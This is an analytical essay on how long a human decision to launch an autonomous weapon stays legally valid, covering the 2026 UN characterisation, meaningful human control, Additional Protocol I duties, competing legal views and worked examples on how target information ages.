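# Human control over autonomous weapons launched earlier or from far away: limits on time, area and changing circumstances

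## Weapons that act after, and away from, the human decision

Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A person still decides to release it and sets what kind of target it may attack and, usually, where and for how long. As the news channel Anews explains, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where.

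A weapon can strike a few seconds or several months after a person decides to use it. In that time, vehicles can drive off, soldiers can surrender and civilians can walk into places that were empty. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. People can only do this using information gathered before the strike. Whether a person controls the weapon therefore depends partly on how old that information is when the weapon attacks, and on how much the situation has changed since it was gathered.

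### What makes a weapon autonomous

States argued for more than ten years over how to define autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) records that the Group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 containing an agreed characterisation of "lethal autonomous weapon systems". The text is not legally binding. A review conference that November gave the Group two more years but did not settle whether any future rules will be binding.

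The core of the idea was already in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It covers a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. Under the draft, a system still fits this characterisation if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, or if a particular use destroys only objects and kills no one.

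Shortly before the adoption, the Group's Chair explained for the record how the final wording should be read. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, the Chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, and that the purpose the system was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them.

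This matters for weapons with more than one mode. For example, a pilot might normally steer a drone by video, but its software could find and attack a vehicle if the video link dropped. Its maker could truthfully say that it designed the drone for human control. On the Chair's reading, that intention would not matter, because the drone can also find and attack a vehicle without the pilot.

A test of capability is limited because it classifies weapons but shows little about how they are used. The same munition might search an empty desert for ten minutes or the outskirts of a town for six hours, and it is an autonomous weapon both times. Whether anyone controlled the force it used is a separate question that has to be asked about each use.

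### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The usual name for that second question is "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons. In April 2013, Article 36's *Killer Robots* called on the UK government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

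The government had already promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 objected that "human control" had no content on its own. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some of its mission parameters, so if that were enough, every weapon would count as under human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to set a minimum level of control.

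Article 36 set three requirements above that threshold, without claiming that the list was complete. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

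Limits on time and place were part of the debate over human control from the beginning. Some weapons in service in 2013 already attacked on sensor readings alone, among them ship-mounted systems that shoot down incoming missiles. In a paper that year, Article 36 described the case that such weapons are lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls how long or where it operates. The paper added that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) urged the UK to spell out what human control it would keep over force applied "in particular places and at particular points in time".

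From here on, "meaningful human control" means the standard that people must understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force. States and scholars also use other terms. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* cites Article 36's list of near-equivalents, which includes "appropriate" and "necessary" human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the September 2026 report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

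The choice of adjective probably matters less than the disagreement over whether parameters set before launch provide enough human control. Turkey declared in the same United Nations session that references to control and judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that view, a single decision before launch can provide all the human control. Article 36 thought that parameters alone were clearly not enough. The two positions are closer than they sound if the parameters are tight and the strike comes soon, but the difference grows the longer the weapon stays active.

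### One use, from the last look to the end

A hypothetical munition, with invented figures, illustrates the sequence. It searches for military vehicles, flies at 100 km/h and has a sensor that covers a strip of ground 1 km wide. Its crew launches it 15 km from the edge of its search area, the area in which it may look for targets and attack them.

1. Last observation. A reconnaissance drone films a group of military vehicles and turns for home. This is the latest moment at which a person has current information about the target and its surroundings.
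2. Authorisation. A commander decides to release the munition for stated purposes and within stated limits. The limits include the search area and the target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings that the munition will treat as a target.
3. Launch. The crew sends the munition off.
4. Loss of contact. The munition drops behind a ridge and the radio link fails. Up to this point a person could still have recalled it, that is, aborted the attack, diverted the munition or disarmed it. Afterwards only its lost-contact behaviour remains: whatever its crew set it to do when it can no longer receive commands.
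5. Search. The munition flies back and forth over the search area and compares what its sensor picks up with the target profile.
6. Strike. Something matches, and the munition attacks it.
7. End of function. The munition destroys itself in the strike, runs out of fuel or disarms on a timer. If none of these happens, an armed weapon stays where it fell.

The order can vary. Some weapons never have a link to lose, and others keep theirs until impact.

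The important delay is the time from the last observation to the strike. It begins before launch, because the information ages while staff plan the attack. If planning takes 20 minutes after the reconnaissance drone turns away, and the munition then flies 15 km at 100 km/h, the flight adds 9 minutes. The information is therefore 29 minutes old when the munition reaches its search area. If the munition searches for another 30 minutes before it finds a match, the delay at the strike is 59 minutes, of which the flight to the area accounts for only 9.

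Flight, search and waiting all add to the delay, but they affect the risk differently. During the flight to the search area, the munition cannot attack anything, and the only harm is that the information behind the launch decision gets older. During the search, that information keeps ageing and new objects also come within view of the munition's sensor. At 100 km/h, with a strip 1 km wide, the sensor passes over up to 100 square kilometres an hour if the strips do not overlap. A dormant weapon stays in one place, so the number of objects it encounters depends on the traffic past that spot. An hour of waiting in an empty channel therefore exposes far fewer objects to attack than an hour of searching over a busy road.

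### Distance, delay and change

An operator can control a weapon closely from far away, though public debate tends to assume otherwise. One example is the Reaper, an armed drone that British forces were flying in 2013. The UK government statement that Article 36 reproduced says that the Reaper is not an autonomous system and that all use of its weapons depends on commands from the flight crew. Such a crew can sit thousands of kilometres away on another continent and watch the target until the missile lands, with a delay of seconds. The crew of the invented munition was only 15 km from its search area but attacked on information that was an hour old. A minelayer passes over the spot where its mine will explode, but perhaps months beforehand.

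Distance has some effect on control because a longer route takes longer to fly, which increases the delay, and a longer radio link is easier to break, which reduces the chance of recall. The delay and the chance of recall are therefore the things to measure, rather than distance itself.

The delay before a strike is distinct from any change in the facts during that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while, then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus may look the same throughout, so a sensor could correctly match it both during and after its military use, but an attack after that use ended would hit a civilian object.

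The ICRC contrasts the bus with things that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike, so the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to them. The reasoning is sound, but it does not address other changes that may happen before the strike, such as a tank's crew surrendering or a family sheltering behind the tank.

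The danger of a delay depends on how much changes during it, not just on how long it lasts. An authorisation therefore needs a validity period, which is the time after the last observation during which people may still rely on it. This period cannot be the same for the bus and the warship.

### A chosen object, or any object of a kind

A commander may choose a particular target and send a weapon to it, or describe a kind of target and leave the weapon to find one. The Chair of the UN expert group drew this distinction in his statement before the adoption. He said a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system itself determines what to attack is not such a group, and a weapon that works this way stays within the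 characterisation. By implication, a weapon that can only go to the formation its users identified may fall outside it.

The possible errors also depend on whether the weapon is sent against a chosen object or a class of objects. With a chosen object, somebody once looked at the target, and the doubt is whether it has since moved or changed. With a class, nobody may ever have seen the object that the weapon hits. The commander of the invented munition saw some military vehicles on video, but the authorisation covers any military vehicles the munition finds in the search area, and the first match may be a lorry that arrived ten minutes ago. If it is a farmer's lorry that fits the target profile, the result is a wrong attack, meaning an attack on an object or person that the authorisation did not cover.

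In practice the two cases overlap. A crew can intend to hit one particular ship but fire a missile that homes in on the first ship its seeker detects. Because the seeker responds to any ship in its target class, it determines which ship is sunk, whatever the crew intended.

### Four weapons on the timeline

A sea mine lies dormant for almost all of the time between being laid and exploding. It stays in the water for weeks or months until a hull touches it or the noise, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship sets it off, and it can hit any ship that triggers it. It is debatable whether a simple contact mine "identifies" or "selects" anything, and older treaties deal with mines separately.

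Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for its target after launch. It flies to an area and circles there, for hours if necessary, until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the source. Its users choose the types of radar to attack but may not know which radars of those types will be switched on.

When an anti-ship missile searches for its target, the delay between launch and strike includes both the flight and the search. The US Navy's 1980s anti-ship version of the Tomahawk flew several hundred kilometres towards the place where a ship had been, then searched for it with its own radar. During the flight, the ship could leave the area and others could enter it.

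The delay between the last human observation and the attack is easiest to misjudge when drones are hidden near a target in advance. In June 2025, after many months of preparation, Ukraine's security service launched more than a hundred drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. By Ukrainian accounts, pilots flew them over mobile phone networks and watched through their cameras. The drones had waited a long time, but the delay was short for every drone that a pilot steered to its target, because the last observation came at the end of the wait. If the planners had instead set the drones to take off by themselves when a sensor detected an aircraft, the whole wait would have counted as delay, and the lorries would have been much more like a minefield.

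## Which human decision counts in law, and how long it stays valid

In the invented mission, 59 minutes passed between the last time anyone saw the ground and the strike. International humanitarian law sets no maximum for that delay. It places duties on the people who attack, and lawyers disagree about whether they can meet those duties once, when they release the weapon, or must do so again for each strike.

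### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. Most of the other duties apply to "an attack", so this omission matters for a munition that searches for half an hour, though hardly for a rifle shot that is over in a second.

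Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) interprets the last of these to include weapons whose effects the user cannot control in time or space.

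Article 51(5) adds two prohibitions. An attacker may not bombard a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were a single one. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker also may not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance with this rule depends on what the attacker could foresee. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. If five deaths would not have been excessive, the attacker has not broken the rule.

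Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons and tactics, and to refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances.

In the invented mission, this duty already applies during the 20 minutes of planning. The ICRC holds that attackers must collect and analyse up-to-date information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If the reconnaissance drone could safely have made another pass, the commander should probably have ordered one. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the law can require an attacker to send a drone ahead to locate enemy forces more precisely, unless the risk to the drone is too high or other operations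 need it more.

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to call off or suspend an attack if it later becomes clear that the target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender and those too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. The protection covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight, a test that is hard to apply when nobody is watching the strike.

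### States outside the Protocol

Most states have joined the Protocol, among them Britain, China, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are also not parties. Several of these states make or use armed drones and loitering munitions.

Customary law still binds states that never joined the treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Sandoz, in *Commentary*, warns against declaring that the Protocols as a whole are or are not custom, so each rule has to be assessed separately. The duties described here are fairly clearly customary. The ICRC's study of customary law contains matching rules on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality, precautions, cancellation and people out of the fight. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, accept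 that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks reflect custom, including those in Article 57.

Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian object is being used for military action to presume that it is not. This presumption would matter for the farmer's lorry in the invented mission, but some lawyers deny that it is customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher think the dispute makes little practical difference, since an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about the object would be unlawful anyway.

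### The argument for one judgement at launch

Schmitt and Thurnher's case that a decision at launch can cover later strikes has four premises:

1. The law's duties fall on people, not on weapons.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the last person to decide is usually the commander who orders it into battle. Schmitt and Thurnher call this order "the decisive juncture".
3. The law asks whether that decision was reasonable given the information available, and does not demand perfection.
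4. A commander can settle in advance how the weapon should respond to the situations it is likely to meet.

If all four hold, a careful decision at launch can satisfy the law even though nobody reviews the later strikes. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, takes a similar position.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect software to judge military advantage on its own soon. They propose that people set thresholds beforehand, such as the most civilian harm the weapon may cause in destroying a tank, or the degree of doubt at which it must hold fire. A threshold that nobody can adjust would have to be very conservative. They suggest that in high-intensity fighting, accepting one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable. If the state of the war did not justify even that, the commander should not use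 the weapon. The commander must therefore understand the thresholds other people built into the weapon, in addition to its range and warhead.

An obvious objection is that the commander must decide before knowing what conditions will be at the target when the weapon arrives. A threshold for civilian harm is useless if the weapon cannot detect that a family has moved in next door. Schmitt and Thurnher can reply that militaries have long launched attacks without knowing exactly what conditions the weapon will meet. They mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which can take hours to reach its target, and air-to-air missiles that pilots fire at aircraft they cannot see. Nobody seriously claims that these weapons are unlawful in themselves.

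The reply shows that some delay is lawful, but a cruise missile is only partly comparable to a munition that searches for its target. The missile usually flies to a fixed place that somebody chose, such as a bunker that will still be there in four hours, while the searching munition may attack a vehicle that nobody has seen.

Schmitt and Thurnher think that the more time passes after a person last programs the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon whose settings rely on a study of daily life in the target area, which goes out of date as people change their routines. They also think that a weapon that cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants must at least be confined to places without civilians. Arguably, it also needs a time limit, because few places stay free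 of civilians.

### The argument for a judgement on each strike

Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, asks for more. People must exercise "active and constant" control over every individual attack, which she explains as continuous control or at least frequent, periodic control. They must also limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust in time. Article 36, the organisation that called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, is on this side too. (It takes its name from the Protocol's article on legal reviews of new weapons.)

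The reasoning is that the lawfulness of a strike depends on facts that can change. Whether an object is a military objective depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", and whether a strike is proportionate depends on who is nearby. Each strike is an act of violence with its own target and surroundings. The duty to cancel continues after launch, which makes sense only if somebody may still learn something that changes the judgement. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon for six hours over a wide area has judged a category of objects but has not made the judgement the law requires about each attack.

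How lawyers count attacks also affects the proportionality test. Suppose a crew releases five munitions against five missile launchers, one of which stands beside an occupied block of flats. If the release is one attack, the commander might weigh the deaths in the flats against the value of destroying all five launchers. If each munition is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh those deaths against the value of destroying only the launcher beside the flats.

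Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that the advantage to be weighed is that of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this if the attack is a finite event and its strikes are related. An attacker who sends loitering munitions against several radars to break an air-defence system may take that shared aim into account for each strike. Without such a relationship, each strike needs its own assessment. The prohibition on treating separate objectives in a town as one supports this limit, since it would mean little if an attacker could merge them by putting them all in one search area.

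The main objection to Brehm's view is that it seems to rule out shelling, which can be lawful even though nobody controls a shell after it is fired. Schmitt and Thurnher add that people who watch a target still make terrible mistakes. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them as Iraqi and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

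The example of the shell does not necessarily refute Brehm's standard. A shell is in the air for about a minute and lands near its aim point, so the attack is already tightly limited in time and space. Periodic control also allows gaps between checks. The shootings are stronger evidence that a human check is insufficient than that it is unnecessary. They show that the person checking needs good information and enough time to use it.

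### Many attacks that begin at the same moment

The ICRC combines parts of both positions. It treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, but holds that every one of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and if a weapon needs no further intervention after activation, they can make them only beforehand. It also points to a 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

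The wording of Article 57 fits quite well with reading an attack by a searching munition as a process that runs from release to strike, with the law applying throughout. People must refrain from "deciding to launch" an unlawful attack, so the attack begins at launch. They must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so it continues after launch.

Under this reading, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, whatever triggers it, across the whole search area and for as long as the weapon is active. The assessment must cover all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this unless strict limits on targets, time and area keep the number of possible outcomes small.

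The ICRC wants users to "ensure" that all possible strikes comply. Military lawyers may object that this amounts to a guarantee, which no commander can give about any weapon. But the standard is limited to reasonably foreseeable changes, which brings it closer to the one that Schmitt and Thurnher apply. Queguiner, writing about precautions in general, argues that the rules are clear standards even though their wording is flexible enough to allow for inevitable mistakes.

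Schmitt and Thurnher, Brehm and the ICRC all accept that the commander must look ahead, and that this gets harder as time and area grow. They differ on the legal effect of a long gap without human review. Schmitt and Thurnher count it against the reasonableness of the launch, while Brehm holds that the gap itself can mean that the control the law requires is missing. The ICRC's reading leads to results closer to Brehm's, because it accepts very few situations in which a commander could foresee enough.

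### Why a lawful target may stop being one

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. It loses that status when either condition is no longer met.

The four kinds of contribution last for different lengths of time. A tank contributes by its nature, and will normally still do so tomorrow. A hotel that houses troops contributes by its use, which ends when they leave. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross contributes by its purpose, which depends on their plans, and a sensor is poorly suited to detect those. For this legal reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Such objects are also easier to tell apart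 from civilian ones, whereas a weapon that searches for utility trucks taken over by soldiers may attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Even if a target remains a military objective, attacking it may become disproportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post has more military value early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and that destroying a tank has more value when it is firing on friendly troops than when it is far behind the front. Five civilian deaths could therefore be proportionate on the day of the launch and excessive a week later.

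People's legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC notes that no single agreed gesture means surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to pick it up. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that using large numbers of these weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could break the separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

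Restricting a weapon to vehicles reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a tank crew climbs out and surrenders beside the tank, the tank is still a military objective. The text of the proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so it gives the surrendered crew no explicit protection from a strike on the tank.

In law, an authorisation can be valid only for as long as the commander can reasonably expect every fact that makes the strike lawful to stay true. The time limit therefore depends on the fact likely to change first. For a tank on a public road, that is probably the absence of civilian traffic, which may last minutes, even though the enemy may use the tank for years.

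### The duty to cancel when nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when a reason to do so "becomes apparent". If nobody watches the target, arguably nothing becomes apparent and the duty never arises. Under that reading, an attacker could reduce its duties by choosing to see less. A reading at the other extreme would require attackers to be able to cancel every attack after launch, which would outlaw artillery shells.

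The ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. Under that wording, a crew does not break the law by failing to recall a munition it cannot reach. But the ICRC's study of customary law places the duty on each party to the conflict, so it should also cover what other units learn. If soldiers at an observation post see a school bus enter the search area while the munition can still receive commands, the army cannot excuse itself on the ground that the launch crew did not see the bus.

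In the invented mission, the commander could cancel during the first 20 minutes by not launching. After the launch, the crew could recall the munition until it dropped behind the ridge. From then on, nobody could act on a change in circumstances, even if someone noticed it. The duty to cancel has no practical effect in that last period, so the legal question becomes whether the commander should have chosen a weapon that could not be recalled for part of its flight.

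Choosing such a weapon can itself break the law, because Article 57(2)(a) covers the choice of means. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a weapon that lets a person intervene is available and practicable, and would reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to use it. The ICRC also says that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation timer is not enough by itself to satisfy the duty to take precautions.

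Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar result from the other side of the debate. They consider it forbidden to use an autonomous weapon if it would probably cause more civilian harm than one under human control, provided that the alternative would neither make the mission less likely to succeed nor put its operator at significant risk. They stress that the same rule can favour autonomy, because an autonomous weapon with better sensors might cause less harm than the piloted aircraft that would otherwise be used.

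The agreement matters because it does not depend on when an attack begins. A lawyer can ask which other weapons the commander had, whether they could have done the job, and how much a chance to intervene would have reduced the expected harm. If the enemy was jamming every radio link in the area, a recall command would have reduced that harm very little. If the commander had a piloted drone ready nearby and chose the autonomous weapon to save effort, the choice is hard to defend.

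When no alternative exists, the commander can still decide not to attack, and must do so if foreseeable changes make an indiscriminate or disproportionate strike likely. According to a summary of the law by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A commander who will have no later information has to allow for those changes before the launch.

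### Three cases

An autonomous weapon spends ten minutes searching for an enemy warship in open sea, where a patrol aircraft has just found no other vessels. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether the launch was reasonable, and it probably was. The search could plausibly fit between two of Brehm's periodic checks. A warship is a military objective by nature and no civilians are nearby, so the attack also meets most of the ICRC's conditions. The ICRC would still want human supervision or, where that is not feasible, a way for the weapon to neutralise itself.

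All of this depends on how old the patrol report is. If the aircraft left three hours before the search began, a fishing fleet has had three hours to arrive, even though the search itself lasts only ten minutes.

The Protocol applies less directly at sea than on land. Under Article 49(3), its rules on protecting civilians from attack cover sea warfare only where it may affect people or objects on land. A strike on a ship far from shore falls mainly under customary law and the law of naval warfare, though Article 57(4) still requires the attacker to take all reasonable precautions at sea.

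With enough fuel, the hypothetical munition searches for military vehicles near a town for six hours, from early morning until noon. During that time, people drive to work, deliver goods and visit the market. If civilian lorries could foreseeably match the target profile, the ICRC would call the launch an indiscriminate attack. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably also find the launch unreasonable, because the munition's settings would depend on traffic patterns that change within hours.

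These views diverge if the target is harder to mistake for anything civilian. Suppose the munition attacks only a type of air-defence radar that the enemy keeps on fenced sites outside the town. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach might allow a six-hour search if the commander had good reason to think the fences would keep people out. Brehm would still require people to check during the six hours and to be able to respond. The ICRC would object to the length of the search and to the civilians nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach leaves the most room for error because it relies on a prediction that nobody will check before the strike.

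A commander watches soldiers board a civilian bus and sends an autonomous weapon to attack it. Before the weapon strikes, the soldiers get off and civilians get on. The weapon hits the intended vehicle, but the attack is wrong because the commander authorised a strike on a bus that was carrying soldiers.

If the law judges only the launch, whether the attack was lawful depends on what the commander could foresee at that point. Launching a weapon at a bus carrying soldiers on an empty road might be reasonable if the flight takes two minutes, but not if it takes an hour, because buses stop and passengers change. A commander who had good grounds to expect the soldiers to stay on board may have acted lawfully even though civilians died. Separate tests determine whether anyone committed a crime.

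If each strike needs its own judgement, the commander's good grounds at launch are not enough to make the strike lawful, because nobody judged the bus when the civilians were on it. Not every mistake would be unlawful, since a pilot who watches the bus until the strike and reasonably fails to notice the change may also have complied with the law. But Article 57(2)(b) requires a pilot who sees civilians boarding to break off the attack. If the commander could have sent that pilot and instead chose a weapon that nobody could watch or recall, that choice may have been unlawful on either view.

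## How quickly knowledge of the target goes out of date

Two rough calculations help a commander judge how long to rely on the last observation of a target. If the target can move, staff can work out how far it could have travelled since the last sighting. If it is fixed, they can estimate how often the relevant facts about such a place change. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

### Where a moving target may be

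A ship that a patrol aircraft saw an hour ago could have sailed in any direction since. If v is its top speed and t is the delay, it is somewhere inside a circle around its last known position, with radius

r = v × t

This circle is the area of uncertainty, meaning the area in which the target may now be. Its size is

A = π × r² = π × v² × t²

Because the delay is squared, doubling it makes the area four times as large. Doubling the target's speed has the same effect.

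A ship that can do 20 knots (nautical miles an hour) could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its last known position after 60 minutes, a circle of about 1,257 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes the radius is 10 nautical miles and the area about 314 square nautical miles. If neutral ships are spread evenly, with one in every 100 square nautical miles, the larger circle contains about 12.6 of them and the smaller one about 3.1.

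| Delay | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 79 | 0.8 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 314 | 3.1 |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 1,257 | 12.6 |
| 120 minutes | 40 | 5,027 | 50.3 |

How many of those ships the weapon would mistake for its target depends on its sensor and target profile as well.

The circle shows where the ship could be, but not where it probably is. A ship that zigzags will end up nearer the centre than one that holds its course. A captain who has noticed the patrol aircraft may head for the edge at full speed. The first position is also rarely exact. If it was wrong by up to 2 nautical miles, the radius after half an hour is 12 nautical miles instead of 10, and the area rises from 314 to 452 square nautical miles.

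Staff can shrink the area to a sixth of the circle if they assume the ship will stay within 30 degrees either side of its last heading. After an hour, the smaller area is about 209 square nautical miles and has two neutral ships in it. However, this reduction depends on a guess about what an enemy captain will do.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes that the crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an enemy ship, with an estimated range. If the missile had found nothing by the end of that flight, it began a radar search meant to cover the area the ship could have reached at top speed since the launch. *Raytheon (General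 Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference entry, adds that the missile flew a winding path and also scanned for enemy radar signals.

That entry gives a range of 250 nautical miles and a speed of 880 km/h, so a flight to full range took about 32 minutes. A ship at 20 knots could cover 10.5 nautical miles in that time, which makes the area of uncertainty about 350 square nautical miles if the ship was sighted at the moment of launch. If the sighting was already an hour old, the ship had 92 minutes to move and the area was about 2,900 square nautical miles, more than eight times as large. A search pattern based only on the time since launch would have missed most of that area.

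The US Navy had good reason to worry about old sightings. Its evaluation of its 1978 tests and fleet exercises, described in the February 1981 report *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, showed that its ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited. Identifying ships was especially difficult. Ships and submarines could not do these tasks with their own equipment alone, so they had to combine their sensors with remote ones or borrow scarce aircraft. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the usable range of the anti-ship Tomahawk without such outside help was apparently less than 50 miles. The missile could fly at least five times that far.

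The Navy tried to solve this mainly by moving information faster. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog post that draws largely on a book by the naval historian Norman Friedman, describes how new computers combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction finders, and used each ship's course and speed to estimate its position between reports. The delay in getting a report from sensor to shooter fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than one. Cutting the delay from three hours to one would shrink the area where the ship might be to a ninth of its size. Planners also chose flight paths on which the missile was likely to detect its target and unlikely to detect merchant ships.

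By the same account, the missile could have flown about 450 nautical miles, but the fuel used in flying a search pattern cut its effective range to about 250.

These measures did not satisfy the Navy. Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which crews fired 139 missiles, of which 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The Navy wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. The post does not identify the simulation, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

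The Navy retired the missile in the early 1990s without ever using it in combat. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to targeting problems. The fleet could not at the time identify and locate ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way while a subsonic missile flew towards it. Naval Gazing also cites the end of the Cold War, after which the Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Both explanations are probably right. The targeting problem existed from the start, but the Navy accepted it while it still faced a large Soviet fleet.

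### Vehicles on land

Vehicles on land can be just as hard to find again. The National Academies' *Weapons*, an appendix to a study of naval information networks, gives the example of a subsonic weapon that takes about a minute and a half to reach a target 30 km away. By then, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h has moved about 1 km. The weapon will probably miss unless the crew allowed for the movement or the weapon receives updates in flight.

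The delay in the invented mission is much longer, at 29 minutes by the time the munition reaches its search area. If the military vehicles drove off at 40 km/h as soon as the reconnaissance drone turned for home, they could by then be anywhere within 19 km, a circle of nearly 1,200 square kilometres. After another 30 minutes the circle covers about 4,900 square kilometres and the munition has searched 50 of them, so it has little chance of finding the vehicles if they did leave.

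A circle overstates the area a lorry can reach, because rivers, woods and steep slopes get in the way. Staff with a good map can draw a smaller area, and the US Navy has worked on software for this. *Decision Support for Time Critical Strike* (Silvia, 2005) presents a prototype for land targets. However, a smaller area is not always safer, because the roads a military lorry is limited to also carry most of the civilian traffic.

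### How long a fixed site stays the same

A bunker cannot drive off, but the soldiers inside can leave and civilians can move in. Suppose that relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of h per hour. To find the chance that nothing has changed after a delay t, divide the delay into many short steps. In each step the chance of no change is slightly less than one, and the chance of no change over the whole delay is all these chances multiplied together. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches

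P(no change) = exp(−h × t)

where exp is the exponential function.

If a relevant change happens once every five hours on average, h is 0.2 per hour. A commander who accepts a 5% chance that something relevant has changed needs exp(−0.2 × t) to be at least 0.95. That means t can be at most 0.26 hours, so the validity period is about 15 minutes.

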